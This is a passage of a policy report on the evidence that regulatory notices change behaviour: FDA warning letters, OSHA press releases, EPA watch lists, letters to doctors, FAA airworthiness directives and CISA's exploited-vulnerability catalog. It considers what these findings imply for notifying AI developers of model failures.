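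A warning about one site thus became evidence about the company's whole system for preventing violations. A letter about a withdrawn AI model could likewise be evidence against the developer's testing if the developer tested the replacement the same way.

Earlier warnings can also affect who faces charges. According to Hogan Lovells' *Re-emergence of FDA Park Doctrine prosecutions*, the FDA's list of factors includes whether the violation reflects a pattern of illegal behavior or a failure to heed prior warnings. The company official's knowledge is another factor, although a misdemeanor charge does not require it. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) concluded that the factors were "not really criteria at all". The list doesn't bind the agency, which can refer a case for prosecution even when some factors are absent.

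### Replies and follow-up

The evidence that FDA warning letters work is stronger for getting firms to reply than for getting them to fix faults or keep them fixed. It comes mainly from *FDA Warning Letters* (1999), a review by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. Reviewers tracked the warning letters that six randomly selected FDA district offices issued in fiscal year 1996 and interviewed 24 recipients from across the country.

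Almost 90% of firms replied in writing within 15 days and described the corrections they intended to make. Within a few days, one firm that had advertised a product as "FDA-approved" sent the agency a new advertisement without the phrase.

The reviewers called the letters effective and reported that the FDA had followed up appropriately in about 97% of cases, though some of that follow-up was very light.

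| What the FDA did after the letter | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reinspected and noted no violations | 20% |
| Reinspected, noted violations and issued a new list of observations | 30% |
| Reinspected, noted violations and sent another warning letter | 1% |
| Reinspected, noted violations and took other compliance action | 5% |
| Reinspected, noted violations and took no action | 3% |
| Received documents from the firm as proof of compliance | 12% |
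| Held meetings or made phone calls | 3% |
| Made sure that the firm replied, with no further check required | 23% |
| Did nothing, although follow-up seemed warranted | 3% |

The FDA went back to almost 60% of the firms and found violations at about two-thirds of those it revisited. Only one letter in five led to an inspection that found nothing wrong. The visits took place an average of 278 days after the letter, and almost a quarter took place more than a year after it.

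District staff regarded the remaining violations as minor and the firms' progress as satisfactory. They may well have been right, since a large factory could correct a serious fault and still have small ones, but this was the FDA's own assessment. The reviewers also counted repeat and new violations together, so their figures don't show how often the fault named in a letter came back.

It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the letters. Firms told the interviewers that they had often fixed everything on the inspectors' list weeks or months before the letter arrived, in which case the inspection had prompted the fixes. Under the current manual, before officials send a letter, they consider whether they can reasonably expect prompt correction, so recipients may be more cooperative than violators in general. The review did not compare recipients with similar firms that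 got no letter, a problem that randomized trials of other official letters were designed to solve.

The reviewers found that almost 20% of the letters in the district offices' files were missing from the headquarters database, and about 16% of those in the database were missing from the district files. This weakness bears directly on prior notice, because an agency needs to be able to find its letter to prove what it told a company in 1996.

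### Whether recipients correct the fault

To check whether companies corrected violations, outside researchers have looked for the products the FDA cited. In a 2022 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Pieter Cohen of Harvard Medical School and colleagues searched online for 31 weight-loss and sports supplements that the FDA had named in warning letters because they contained prohibited stimulants. Long (2022), in *Research*, written for a supplement industry journal, reported that manufacturers had recalled only one of them. Nine were still on sale an average of six years after the letters, and five of those nine contained at least one prohibited ingredient.

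Some of the violations were easy to spot because four of the nine products listed a prohibited ingredient on the label. One product that the FDA had cited in 2019 for the stimulant DMHA still contained it, at 145.5 milligrams per serving. A German medicine with the same ingredient had contained at most 33 milligrams.

The title of Medical Xpress' *Supplement manufacturers often ignore FDA warning letters* (2022) slightly overstates these numbers. Researchers could not find the other 22 products online. Their makers may have withdrawn them because of the letters, renamed them or gone out of business. The study therefore shows that a warning can fail completely, but it doesn't give the share of companies that complied.

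Cohen criticized the FDA for leaving products on sale after identifying them as illegal. Trade associations were just as critical. Megan Olsen of the Council for Responsible Nutrition said bad actors had to see more risk than gain in breaking the law. The FDA had asked Congress for clearer authority over products sold as supplements that do not legally qualify as supplements. Cohen thought the agency already had enough authority for cases like these. Dan Fabricant, who had run the agency's supplement division before leading another trade association, agreed and blamed a lack of "willpower".

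Two earlier studies had similar findings. In 2014 Cohen reported on supplements still on sale after recalls over hidden drugs, and two-thirds still contained a drug. A recall is a stronger step than a letter. A 2018 study compared samples of 12 supplements bought in 2014 and 2017, after the FDA had issued public notices about four stimulants and written to dozens of companies. *Study Finds Stimulants in Supplements After FDA Action* (Mezher, 2018) reported that nine of the 12 still contained at least one of the four, although three of the stimulants had become less common. The researchers tested only one sample of each product.

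Tobacco sellers provide a larger sample and a simpler test, because the FDA's letters named specific products and told the sellers to stop selling them within 15 days. Apollonio, Dennehy and colleagues (2024), in *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing*, checked a random sample of retailers that had received letters in 2020 and 2021, mostly about e-cigarettes. The letters listed websites for 57 of them. Three to 18 months later:

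- 20 still offered a product named in their letter
- 13 no longer showed any of the named products
- 10 had taken their websites down or made them inaccessible
- 14 had sites on which the researchers could not tell, in some cases because photographs hid the product labels

At least 35% had therefore ignored the instruction, or as many as 60% if all the unclear cases were violations. An earlier study of online sellers that received letters in 2018 found that only 16.8% failed to correct their violations. Apollonio and colleagues suggest that compliance worsened after the pandemic began, but the violations had also changed. The 2018 letters were almost all about marketing or selling e-cigarettes to minors, while most of the later ones concerned products without authorization, and giving up a product costs a shop more than changing an advertisement.

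### Slow letters and rare close-outs

Close-out letters should be a better measure of correction, because the FDA sends one only after confirming that the firm has fixed the violations. They have become uncommon. Li and Gibbs, who work at a Washington law firm, reviewed 3,678 warning letters issued between January 2020 and September 2025 and found close-outs for 431, or 11.7%, compared with 17.8% in 2011. Firms that received a close-out waited 486 days on average. Li and Gibbs expect that most open letters will never be closed.

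Some of the letters were too recent to have been closed, and none from 2025 had been. Leaving those out raises the rate only to about 13%. A missing close-out does not prove that the fault remains. The FDA does not send a close-out letter when a violation cannot by its nature be corrected or when the firm has gone out of business. It may also refuse one to an online seller that has only edited its website, because the seller could easily restore the old claims. Li and Gibbs think the low rate reflects both companies that never finish the process and understaffing at the FDA, and they do not expect the agency's recent job cuts to help.

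The letters are also slow. Under the FDA's manual, a letter that needs headquarters approval should go out about 30 working days after the inspection ends, but Li and Gibbs calculated an average of 124 days. In 1996, headquarters review alone took an average of 121 days, and fewer than 2% of reviews met the 15-day target. An AI developer might well have replaced the model in question before a letter on that schedule arrived.

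The FDA has kept sending letters despite the backlog. It issued 408 in the first eight months of 2025, slightly more than in the same months of 2024 (388) or 2023 (376), though fewer than in each of the three years before that. On September 9, 2025, after President Trump signed a memorandum about misleading drug advertisements, it issued 68, breaking the previous one-day record of 29. If the agency continues to send letters at this rate and closes few of them, the number of companies with an unresolved warning will keep growing, and an unresolved warning will be weaker evidence about any one of them.

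### New faults in place of old ones

Some recipients remove the ingredient that the FDA objected to and add another that is just as illegal. In Cohen's 2022 study, four labels declared a prohibited ingredient, but only one listed the ingredient named in the original letter. A supplement that the FDA had cited in 2015 for a stimulant called BMPEA turned out to contain three other illicit ones. In the 2018 comparison, too, one of the four stimulants appeared only in the samples bought after the FDA had acted.

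Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, found the same pattern in ten years of FDA warnings about supplements that contained unapproved drugs. The FDA caught 28 products more than once, at least six months apart, and 19 of those contained new unapproved drugs the second or third time. The 28 were 3.8% of all the products in the warnings, but the FDA tests only a small part of the market, so it probably missed many repeat offenses. Most of the warnings were recalls or public notices, and only seven of the 776 entries were warning letters, so the study is weak evidence about the letters.

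A company that changes ingredients in this way has complied with a narrow reading of the warning. If a letter about an AI system described a single harmful response, the developer could likewise block that response and leave closely related ones in place. Under the FDA's manual, staff can address this problem by asking a manufacturer to investigate the cause of a violation and explain how it will prevent similar ones. They can also judge a correction partly by whether it extends to related products and facilities.

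### Firms that need the FDA and firms that do not

A drug maker has strong reasons to respond even though the letter is not an order. While violations of manufacturing rules remain, the FDA may withhold approval of new drug applications that list the firm as a manufacturer, and may refuse to issue the certificates the firm needs for exports. Makers of medical devices face similar restrictions. Other federal agencies may consider the firm's record when they award contracts. The HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the threat of such consequences made the letters more effective, and that the publicity could badly damage a firm's reputation and revenue.

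Supplement companies do not need the FDA's approval before they start selling, so the agency cannot pressure them by withholding it. Inspectors may also have nowhere to visit if a company sells online and has no physical premises. New e-cigarettes do need authorization, but most of the retailers in the tobacco study were already selling products without it, so the power to refuse authorization gave the FDA little leverage over them.

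AI developers fall between these groups. A large developer is as easy to find as a drug maker and has a reputation to protect, but it can release an ordinary chatbot without FDA approval, much as a supplement company can release a new pill.

No study has directly compared firms that need approval with firms that don't, and the research on each group measured different things. The inspector general's reviewers relied mainly on FDA files, while the supplement researchers bought the products and tested them. Regular access to a factory isn't enough by itself, either. Food plants generally don't need product approval, but they are inspected. In 2017 the inspector general reported that the FDA had consistently failed to make timely return visits to plants with significant violations. When the agency did act, it often relied on the plants to correct the violations voluntarily.

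## Controlled studies of publicity and warning letters

The FTC's case count and the supplements that stayed on sale after an FDA letter don't show what the companies would have done without a notice. Economists have found or created comparisons that help answer this for workplaces, paper mills and doctors, and their results differ widely. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, estimated that one press release about a dangerous workplace reduced violations at neighboring workplaces by 73%. A randomized trial of letters to doctors detected no effect.

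### Why case counts cannot show deterrence

Regulators send warning letters to factories that look bad. A factory that has just had an accident or a run of complaints is often at its worst, so it would probably look better a year later even without a letter. In a before-and-after comparison, that recovery looks like an effect of the letter. Comparing recipients with other factories can hide a real improvement, because the recipients were worse to begin with and may still be worse afterward.

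Changes in the number of cases are also hard to interpret. Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026) covers data that six senators released on the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The data show 20% fewer inspections in 2025 and 42% fewer fines for severe violations. Fines may have fallen because workplaces became safer, but inspectors also find fewer violations when they make fewer visits.

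Inspections create a further problem, because a regulator usually sees violations only at the sites it inspects, and a warning can change which sites those are. Suppose a town has one dangerous plant with ten violations and four ordinary plants with two each. After an accident at the dangerous plant, inspectors visit it and make routine visits to two ordinary plants, finding an average of 4.7 violations. In a similar town, a newspaper story prompts the dangerous plant to fix the one fault that would have caused the accident. Inspectors therefore visit only two ordinary plants and find an average of two violations. Violations seem 57% lower in the second town, but the true total is 17 instead of 18.

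Johnson sets this out formally. Among the facilities that inspectors visit, the difference between those exposed to a warning and those not exposed has two parts:

observed difference = effect of the warning + difference in who gets inspected

The second part is the difference between the numbers of violations the two inspected groups would have had if nobody had warned either of them. In the example, this difference accounts for the whole apparent fall. The bias can also make violations appear to rise. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, examine whether OSHA's publicity changes the number of tips from employees. If the publicity brings in more tips about dangerous plants, inspectors will find more violations after a release even if no workplace has become worse.

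To address this problem, Johnson checked the results against inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which do not depend on an accident or complaint at the facility.

### Press releases at the $40,000 line

OSHA cannot visit most of the workplaces it regulates. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, which covered fewer than 1% of 8 million workplaces. Under the Obama administration, the agency therefore tried to increase the effect of each large fine by publicizing it. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, called this "regulation by shaming".

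Some OSHA regional offices were already issuing press releases about fines before headquarters required it. In April 2009 OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release about missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. The next month, headquarters told all ten regions to issue a release whenever the fines from an inspection reached a set amount, which was $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in three. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

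OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had little chance to aim just below it. A factory fined $39,000 is likely to be much like one fined $41,000, except that the second is more likely to appear in the newspaper. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It removes much of the first selection problem because, near the cutoff, small chance differences in how inspectors calculate fines largely determine who gets the publicity.

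Johnson mainly studied inspections over the following three years at other facilities in the same sector and within 5 kilometers (about 3 miles) of the fined workplace. The sectors are broad, and all of manufacturing counts as one, although news summaries often describe these facilities as being in the same industry.

Regional offices followed the rule loosely. Some inspectors sent in their information too late for a release, and some smaller fines got one because the hazard was new. A fine just over the line raised the chance of a release by only about 24 percentage points. The 73% figure therefore takes two steps:

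- Neighbors of facilities just over the line had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection, compared with an average of about 2.3 for neighbors of facilities just under it.
- Since only about 24 in every 100 crossings of the line produced an additional release, the effect of a release itself is about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7 fewer violations. That is 73% of 2.3.

Johnson's final estimate of a 73% fall is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.64 violations, so the data are consistent with a fall of only about 20% or with the elimination of every violation. The evidence that the releases helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

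The checks suggest that the effect is real. Johnson's 2017 draft of the paper reports no effect when he tested cutoffs at other amounts. Before 2009, New England and the Southeast already used a $40,000 cutoff, and neighbors improved after a fine crossed that amount only in those two regions. Facilities in other sectors showed no change at any distance. When Johnson considered only preplanned inspections, the estimated effect on neighbors' fines was almost as large, though less certain.

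The releases also seem to have reduced the most serious problems. Neighbors of facilities just over the line had 0.05 fewer violations per inspection that OSHA classed as repeat or willful, compared with an average of 0.12. In the 2017 draft, they also had 47% fewer inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of several workers. These estimates are hard to take literally, because scaling them up in the way that produces the 73% would turn both into falls of more than 100%, which is impossible. Serious accidents and repeat violations are so rare that chance can strongly affect the numbers.

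### What 210 inspections means

Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. As he explained in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020), OSHA makes about 311 inspections of facilities in the same sector within 31 miles in the three years after a release, and the release reduces violations at those facilities by about 30%. An earlier study had found that an ordinary inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at a facility's next inspection. These rounded figures give about 194 inspections (311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48), close to the published 210.

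The 2017 draft gave a minimum of only 40. Johnson had counted just the facilities within 3 miles, where OSHA made about 20 inspections, so most of the increase comes from counting facilities over a wider area. The estimate also depends on how effective an inspection is. The draft put the reduction from an inspection at between 28% and 48%, and the lower figure would make a release equivalent to more than 300 inspections. But the calculation counts only improvements at the inspected facility. If neighboring facilities also improve when they hear of an ordinary inspection, the true number is lower.

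OSHA could not have replaced inspections with press releases, because each release reports a large fine that resulted from an inspection. Only about 1% of inspections in Johnson's data led to fines above the cutoff for a press release.

### Newspapers and unions

The effect was larger where the press was more likely to cover the story. Small local newspapers are more likely than large ones to report on a fine at a nearby plant. A press release reduced violations at facilities between 5 and 50 kilometers away by about 50% where the main newspaper served relatively few zip codes, and by about 20% where it served many.

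Unions seem to have mattered even more. A release cut violations within 10 kilometers by about three-quarters in counties with many unionized workplaces, but had no detectable effect in counties with few. Johnson found the same pattern when comparing states without right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that require workers to pay a union, to states with them. Facilities in strongly unionized areas improved whether or not their own workers belonged to a union.

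His explanation is that employers feared what workers would do with the information. A worker who reads that a nearby plant has no guardrails may demand better conditions or leave, and a strong union makes the demand harder to refuse. The union result is weaker evidence than the main one, though, because places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways, and the cutoff doesn't control for those differences.

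Customers can react to publicity too. Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavorings maker that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized the company's violations. Company lawyers told Michaels that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

The neighbors might instead have learned that OSHA was active and might visit them next. Johnson tested one version of this idea, that managers read a release to find out which rules OSHA was enforcing. If they did, they should mainly have fixed the faults it described. But they had 0.22 fewer violations of the rules in the publicized case and also 0.22 fewer of all other rules. Johnson took this as evidence against the idea. However, violations of the publicized rules were less common to begin with, so they fell by about 25% and the others by about 15%. Managers may have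 paid somewhat more attention to the named faults while improving safety in general.

### The named firm and the limits of the design

The evidence is much weaker for specific deterrence, the effect on the workplace that OSHA named. Facilities just over the cutoff later had 1.40 fewer violations than those just under it, compared with an average of 2.54, but this difference depends on inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident. Without those inspections, the difference shrinks to 0.64 violations, with a standard error of 0.74, and fines were if anything higher for facilities just over the cutoff. With only 254 inspections left, Johnson could neither establish a large effect nor rule one out.

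A weaker effect would not be surprising, because OSHA had inspected and fined the facilities on both sides of the cutoff, so all of them already had a reason to improve. A company with a damaged reputation may also have few opportunities to show customers and workers that it has changed, while its neighbors still have good reputations to protect.

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that there are "too many variables" to credit press releases with a fall in injuries, and doubted that they have much long-term effect. The comparison around the cutoff answers most of the first objection, at least for violations. The improvement among neighbors was about as large two to three years after the fine as in the first six months, which fits poorly with his doubt about long-term effects. Foulke's third and stronger point is that a company with a hundred minor violations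 and a $5,000 penalty got no press release, so the policy may have missed some of the worst workplaces.

For the same reason, Johnson's results don't show what effect a release about a $5,000 fine, or about a warning with no fine, would have had. OSHA had also completed an inspection and listed specific violations before it publicized anything.

### Whether the policy survives in 2026

OSHA still publicizes violations, after several interruptions. ISHN's *Cone of silence on enforcement news from US Labor Department* describes six weeks without enforcement news early in the first Trump administration. According to law-firm commentary on JD Supra, the Labor Department later told its agencies to wait until legal proceedings were over before issuing a release, except in extraordinary circumstances. Employers had complained that the releases treated a first accusation as a final finding and stayed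 online after OSHA withdrew the citation. According to the commentary, publicity also often made employers less willing to settle, because their reputations had already been damaged.

The releases stopped again when President Trump returned to office. Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noted that the agency had published nothing since January 16, 2025. OSHA's *News Releases* lists none for February 2025 and none about a newly cited employer until April, but several in most months after that. OSHA recently announced more than $1.6 million in proposed penalties against a powder coating company, so it no longer waits for the final outcome before publicizing a case. It is unclear whether OSHA still uses a fixed dollar amount to decide which employers to name. It also has less to publicize because it is issuing fewer fines for severe violations.

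### Paper mills and the clean air watch list

Large paper mills in the United States must measure what they discharge into rivers and report it every month, so researchers can see violations whether or not an inspector visits. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) used these reports for 217 mills from 1988 to 1996.

Two economists found that an additional fine for water pollution reduced the statewide violation rate among mills by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. In an average month slightly more than 2% of mills were in violation, so a two-thirds fall would leave fewer than 1%. Few violations led to a penalty, and the economists think a fine on one mill showed managers at the others that the state was willing to impose one.

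Regulators also used formal measures that had no direct cost to the mill, most often administrative orders, consent orders and formal notices of noncompliance. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from these measures. A lack of examples doesn't easily explain this result, because 18 of the 23 regulators in the study used them for such violations, while only eight imposed fines.

This is the closest any of the studies comes to testing a formal notice on its own, and the result is discouraging. It is less conclusive than Johnson's, though, because regulators chose which mills to fine and which to notify, and no cutoff or comparable rule separated otherwise similar cases. The two economists also grouped notices with other formal measures. They considered whether mills might have responded to a fine by falsifying their reports, and found that mills with a recent fine in their state reported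 similar rates of compliance whether or not an inspector was present.

Other evidence suggests that an official list can reduce violations without a new fine. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept a monthly internal watch list of facilities under the Clean Air Act. The list's existence and the names on some versions became public from late 2011. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) reports that a facility's probability of violating the law fell by 10 to 15 percentage points when the EPA first put it on the list, and that the public release reduced the probability by 15 to 23 points.

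If the list was internal, companies could not have reacted to it directly, so the first effect may have come from state regulators putting pressure on the facilities. In *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement*, Evans and Stafford (2019) studied whether the EPA used the list, which they call "now-defunct", to informally influence the states, which do most of the enforcement. Unlike a notice of noncompliance that ends up in a file, a watch list can keep regulators returning to the same facility, and that attention may explain much of the effect.

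### Letters to doctors

Letters are easier to test than press releases because a government agency can decide at random who gets one. Medicare, the US health insurance program for older and disabled people, did this with doctors and other providers who prescribed large amounts of Schedule II drugs. These drugs, such as oxycodone, have accepted medical uses but a high potential for abuse.

A trial of letters to Medicare providers covered 1,518 who prescribed far more Schedule II substances than others in the same state and specialty. Some received a letter comparing them with their peers, and the rest did not. The letters were meant to educate providers and make them check their own prescribing, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Reducing inappropriate prescribing of Schedule II substances in Medicare Part D*. Over the next 90 days, researchers found no detectable difference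 in prescribing between the two groups. Sacarny, Yokum and colleagues (2016) reported the result in *Medicare Letters To Curb Overprescribing Of Controlled Substances Had No Detectable Effect*.

Because recipients were chosen at random, the doctors' earlier behavior can't explain the result. But the trial lasted only three months, and some letters may never have reached the intended reader. J-PAL's *Reducing Inappropriate Prescribing of Controlled Substances in the United States* describes plans to use more recent prescribing data for the next letters and to check the mailing addresses, so that more doctors would receive and read them.

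Later letters had more success. In a 2018 trial, stronger and repeated letters about a single drug, the antipsychotic quetiapine, reduced prescribing by about 11%. In another trial, published in *Science* the same year, doctors received a letter telling them that one of their patients had died of an overdose. They then prescribed about 10% less opioid medication.

The three trials show that a letter without a fine can change behavior, but not which of its features matters most. The quetiapine letters were firmer and more frequent than the 2016 ones, and they also concerned one drug instead of a whole class. The overdose letter connected the doctor's work with a particular death, which makes it the closest of the three to notice of fact. A doctor who is told that they prescribe more than others can reply that their patients are sicker, but a death is much harder to explain away.

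### From factories and doctors to AI developers

The largest effects in these studies came from public action that accompanied or followed a fine. OSHA's press releases reached workers, customers and competitors, and the neighbors who responded had seen a real penalty. Fines on paper mills also affected other mills in the state, while notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. Private letters worked best when they were repeated or described a specific harm, but even then the reductions were about a tenth. The percentages are not directly comparable because violations per inspection and days of medication are different measures. Still, the evidence is weakest for a single private letter with general wording and no stated consequence.

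An AI developer would probably learn of a public notice, since the leading firms follow one another closely and the press follows all of them. OSHA's releases changed behavior partly by making news about obscure workplaces. A letter about a well-known chatbot might attract far more attention than a fine at a poultry plant, or it might add little to the daily news coverage the company already gets. Johnson's comparison between local newspapers can't show which would happen.

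The findings about pressure from other people are harder to apply to AI developers. Neighboring workplaces improved only where unions were strong, and the people at risk from unsafe machinery were the employer's own workers. The people at risk from a chatbot are mostly its users, who have no union and may not know that a harmful answer is part of a pattern. Business customers have more leverage, as Starbucks did over its supplier, and employees may have some too. In the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson suggested that social media might partly replace local news and mentioned Google workers who had used it to publicize their employer's practices.

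Recipients of a notice also differ in how easily they can correct the problem. A doctor can write fewer prescriptions the next morning, and a factory can buy a guardrail. A developer notified of sycophancy has to retrain or adjust a model and check that the change has not made something else worse. If the model improved little within 90 days of the notice, the developer might have ignored it or still be working on the problem.

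General deterrence, the best-supported effect in the workplace study, can also influence fewer firms in a small market. Johnson's study covered 481 groups of neighboring facilities and nearly 9,800 inspections, yet the margin of error still ran from a reduction of about 20% in violations to their complete elimination. With five or six large developers, a change of leadership at one company could be mistaken for the effect of a letter, or could hide that effect.

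Because there are few AI companies, a regulator could compare failure modes instead. If it had documented 40, it could notify developers of 20 chosen at random, and of the other 20 six months later, while independent testers measured how often each one occurred. Testers can question a public chatbot at any time, so they would not have to wait for an accident or a complaint to see a violation. The trial would underestimate the effect of notice if the first 20 notices led developers to improve their models generally, much as publicity about one plant seems to have led nearby workplaces to improve. A regulator could hardly justify a six-month delay for a failure that puts lives at risk, so the evidence would come from less dangerous failures.

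## Official lists of faults that must be fixed

Most of the notices described so far left companies to work out what to change. In aviation and software security, officials identify a specific technical fault, name the repair and set a deadline. An aviation regulator can ground an airplane until its operator makes the repair. The US cybersecurity agency has much less power over private companies, but they tend to fix the faults on its list faster than other faults.

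### An airworthiness directive

Under *14 C.F.R. Part 39—Airworthiness Directives*, the Federal Aviation Administration must find that a product has an unsafe condition, and that others built to the same design probably share the problem or will come to have it, before it issues an airworthiness directive. The second finding separates a weakness in the design from a problem with one airplane, much as a failure mode differs from a single bad output. The directive is a legally enforceable rule, and anyone who operates a product that does not meet it is breaking the law.

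In 2025 the nose of an Airbus A320 dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on, the airplane lost little altitude, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus investigated and found that one of the flight-control computers was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104 (*Alert Operators Transmission*, 2025). Airbus sent the alert on November 28. On the same day the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive, and the FAA sent its own to all known US owners and operators.

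The instructions in FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) rely on definitions from EASA (2025):

- The faulty unit was the elevator aileron computer "ELAC B L104", and the acceptable one was "ELAC B L103+".
- The danger was that the computer could move the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, far enough to overload the airplane's structure.
- Operators had to replace or modify the faulty computer before the airplane flew again.
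- With a special permit, an operator could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.
- Nobody could install the faulty unit on certain versions of the airplane.

The directive covered 2,007 US airplanes, of which about 550 might need the repair. The FAA estimated that the repair would take three hours of labor, costing $255 per airplane, but had no figure for the cost of parts. AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025) reported limited disruption. Operators had little reason to put off such a cheap repair, because a grounded airliner earns nothing.

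The FAA moved much faster than the FDA does with its warning letters, which take an average of four months. It skipped the public comment that normally comes before a rule and invited comments afterward. It also acted on a preliminary assessment that described the computer only as a "possible contributing factor". The directive took effect for each operator on the day they received it, and for everyone else on January 6, 2026, after the FAA had published it. From that date, operators were bound even if the letter had never reached them.

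### The catalog of exploited software flaws

Software makers and researchers report far more security flaws than anyone can fix promptly. They reported over 25,000 in 2022, and attackers use less than 4% of known flaws by one official estimate. In November 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore started a catalog of "known exploited vulnerabilities", the flaws that attackers are already using. *BOD 22-01*, a CISA directive, required federal agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date.

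A flaw must meet three criteria, which Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, explain from inside the agency:

1. It has a CVE identifier, a standard number that tells everyone exactly which flaw CISA means.
2. A credible source has evidence that attackers are using it or trying to. Scanning the internet for vulnerable systems does not count.
3. A patch or some other effective mitigation exists.

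Checking each criterion takes work. CISA's analysts may have to get an identifier for a flaw that attackers are already using, or investigate online rumors of an attack. They also search forums and manufacturers' websites for a patch, and if they can't find one, they press the manufacturer to produce one.

The catalog is growing quickly. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026. CISA added 324 of them between January and November 27, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). In all of 2025 it added 245, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. Meanwhile, CISA ended its weekly bulletin of newly reported flaws on September 28, according to Kovacs's *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (2026).

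Under the 2021 directive, deadlines ranged from one week to six months. In June 2026 CISA replaced that directive with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which bases the deadline on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether attackers can automate every step of the attack, and whether they would gain total or only partial control. Depending on these factors, the agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to fix the flaw, or can wait for the next planned upgrade (Heaton, 2026, *CISA has stopped sending the weekly vulnerability list. Read this one instead*). In the most dangerous cases, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Agencies must follow the new timetable from December 7, 2026.

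None of this directly binds a private company. CISA (2022) "strongly urges" all organizations to fix listed flaws but can order only civilian federal agencies to do so. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, even those agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline under the old directive, though they had to report their progress.

The catalog can still affect private companies through contracts. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, has announced that providers must follow its own version of the new rules from December 7 and that it will revoke the certification of any that still do not after March 7, 2027. A cloud company can ignore CISA's advice, but it would then lose its federal customers. The FDA has similar leverage over drug makers that need its approval.

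### Whether companies fix listed flaws faster

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used internet scans that Bitsight, a security company, ran on more than a million organizations. Half of the flaws listed in the catalog were gone within 174 days of when Bitsight first detected them, compared with 621 days for unlisted flaws.

That comparison probably overstates what listing achieves. Attackers are already using the listed flaws, so software makers, security companies and journalists often warn about them too. Listed flaws are also more severe. Nearly 60% of those in the sample had the top severity rating, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones. Among flaws with that rating, organizations fixed listed ones 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but among medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. Organizations also fixed listed flaws that ransomware gangs were known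 to use 2.5 times as fast, on average, as other listed flaws. Listing can't explain that difference, because both groups were in the catalog.

CISA's own estimate of the advantage is much smaller. Goldstein and colleagues report that repairs were on average nine days faster for listed flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems.

The deadlines themselves may have had an effect. Federal agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws on time than other organizations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met 53.6% of deadlines and other organizations met 34.2%. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, but changes over time also suggest that the duty mattered. According to Goldstein and colleagues, the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at the agencies and by 31% among state and local governments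 and infrastructure operators that had volunteered for CISA's scanning service. However, CISA was assessing its own program and gave no starting levels for either group.

Repairs have slowed recently. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, Verizon looked at more than 13,000 organizations and found that they fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The organizations also had more listed flaws to fix, and a list becomes less useful for deciding what to fix first as it grows.

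Two randomized experiments give better evidence that telling people about a fault gets it fixed. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) studied 4,754 websites with a privacy fault that exposed their owners to legal liability. Of the owners who were notified, 56.6% fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of a control group. The rate was highest, at 76.3%, for letters from a legal research group that presented the fault as a legal problem. It was 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that presented it as a privacy issue, but the two messages differed in sender, medium and wording, so the difference can't all be attributed to the legal framing.

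*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,359 German website operators. Within a month, 48.9% of those notified had fixed an information leak, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Letters again worked better than emails. Describing the danger in more detail did not help, and in some cases made letters less effective.

These effects are far larger than those of the letters to American doctors. The most likely reason is that the website owners learned of a specific fault, which many had not known about and which they could correct without changing how they worked. An AI developer will often already know about a failure and will usually find it harder to fix.

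### The Log4j warning

In December 2021 a critical flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to record their activity, became public, and attackers soon began exploiting it. CISA ordered federal agencies to patch it within days (Mintz, *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate Log4j Security Vulnerability*, 2022), but had no power to order private companies to do the same.

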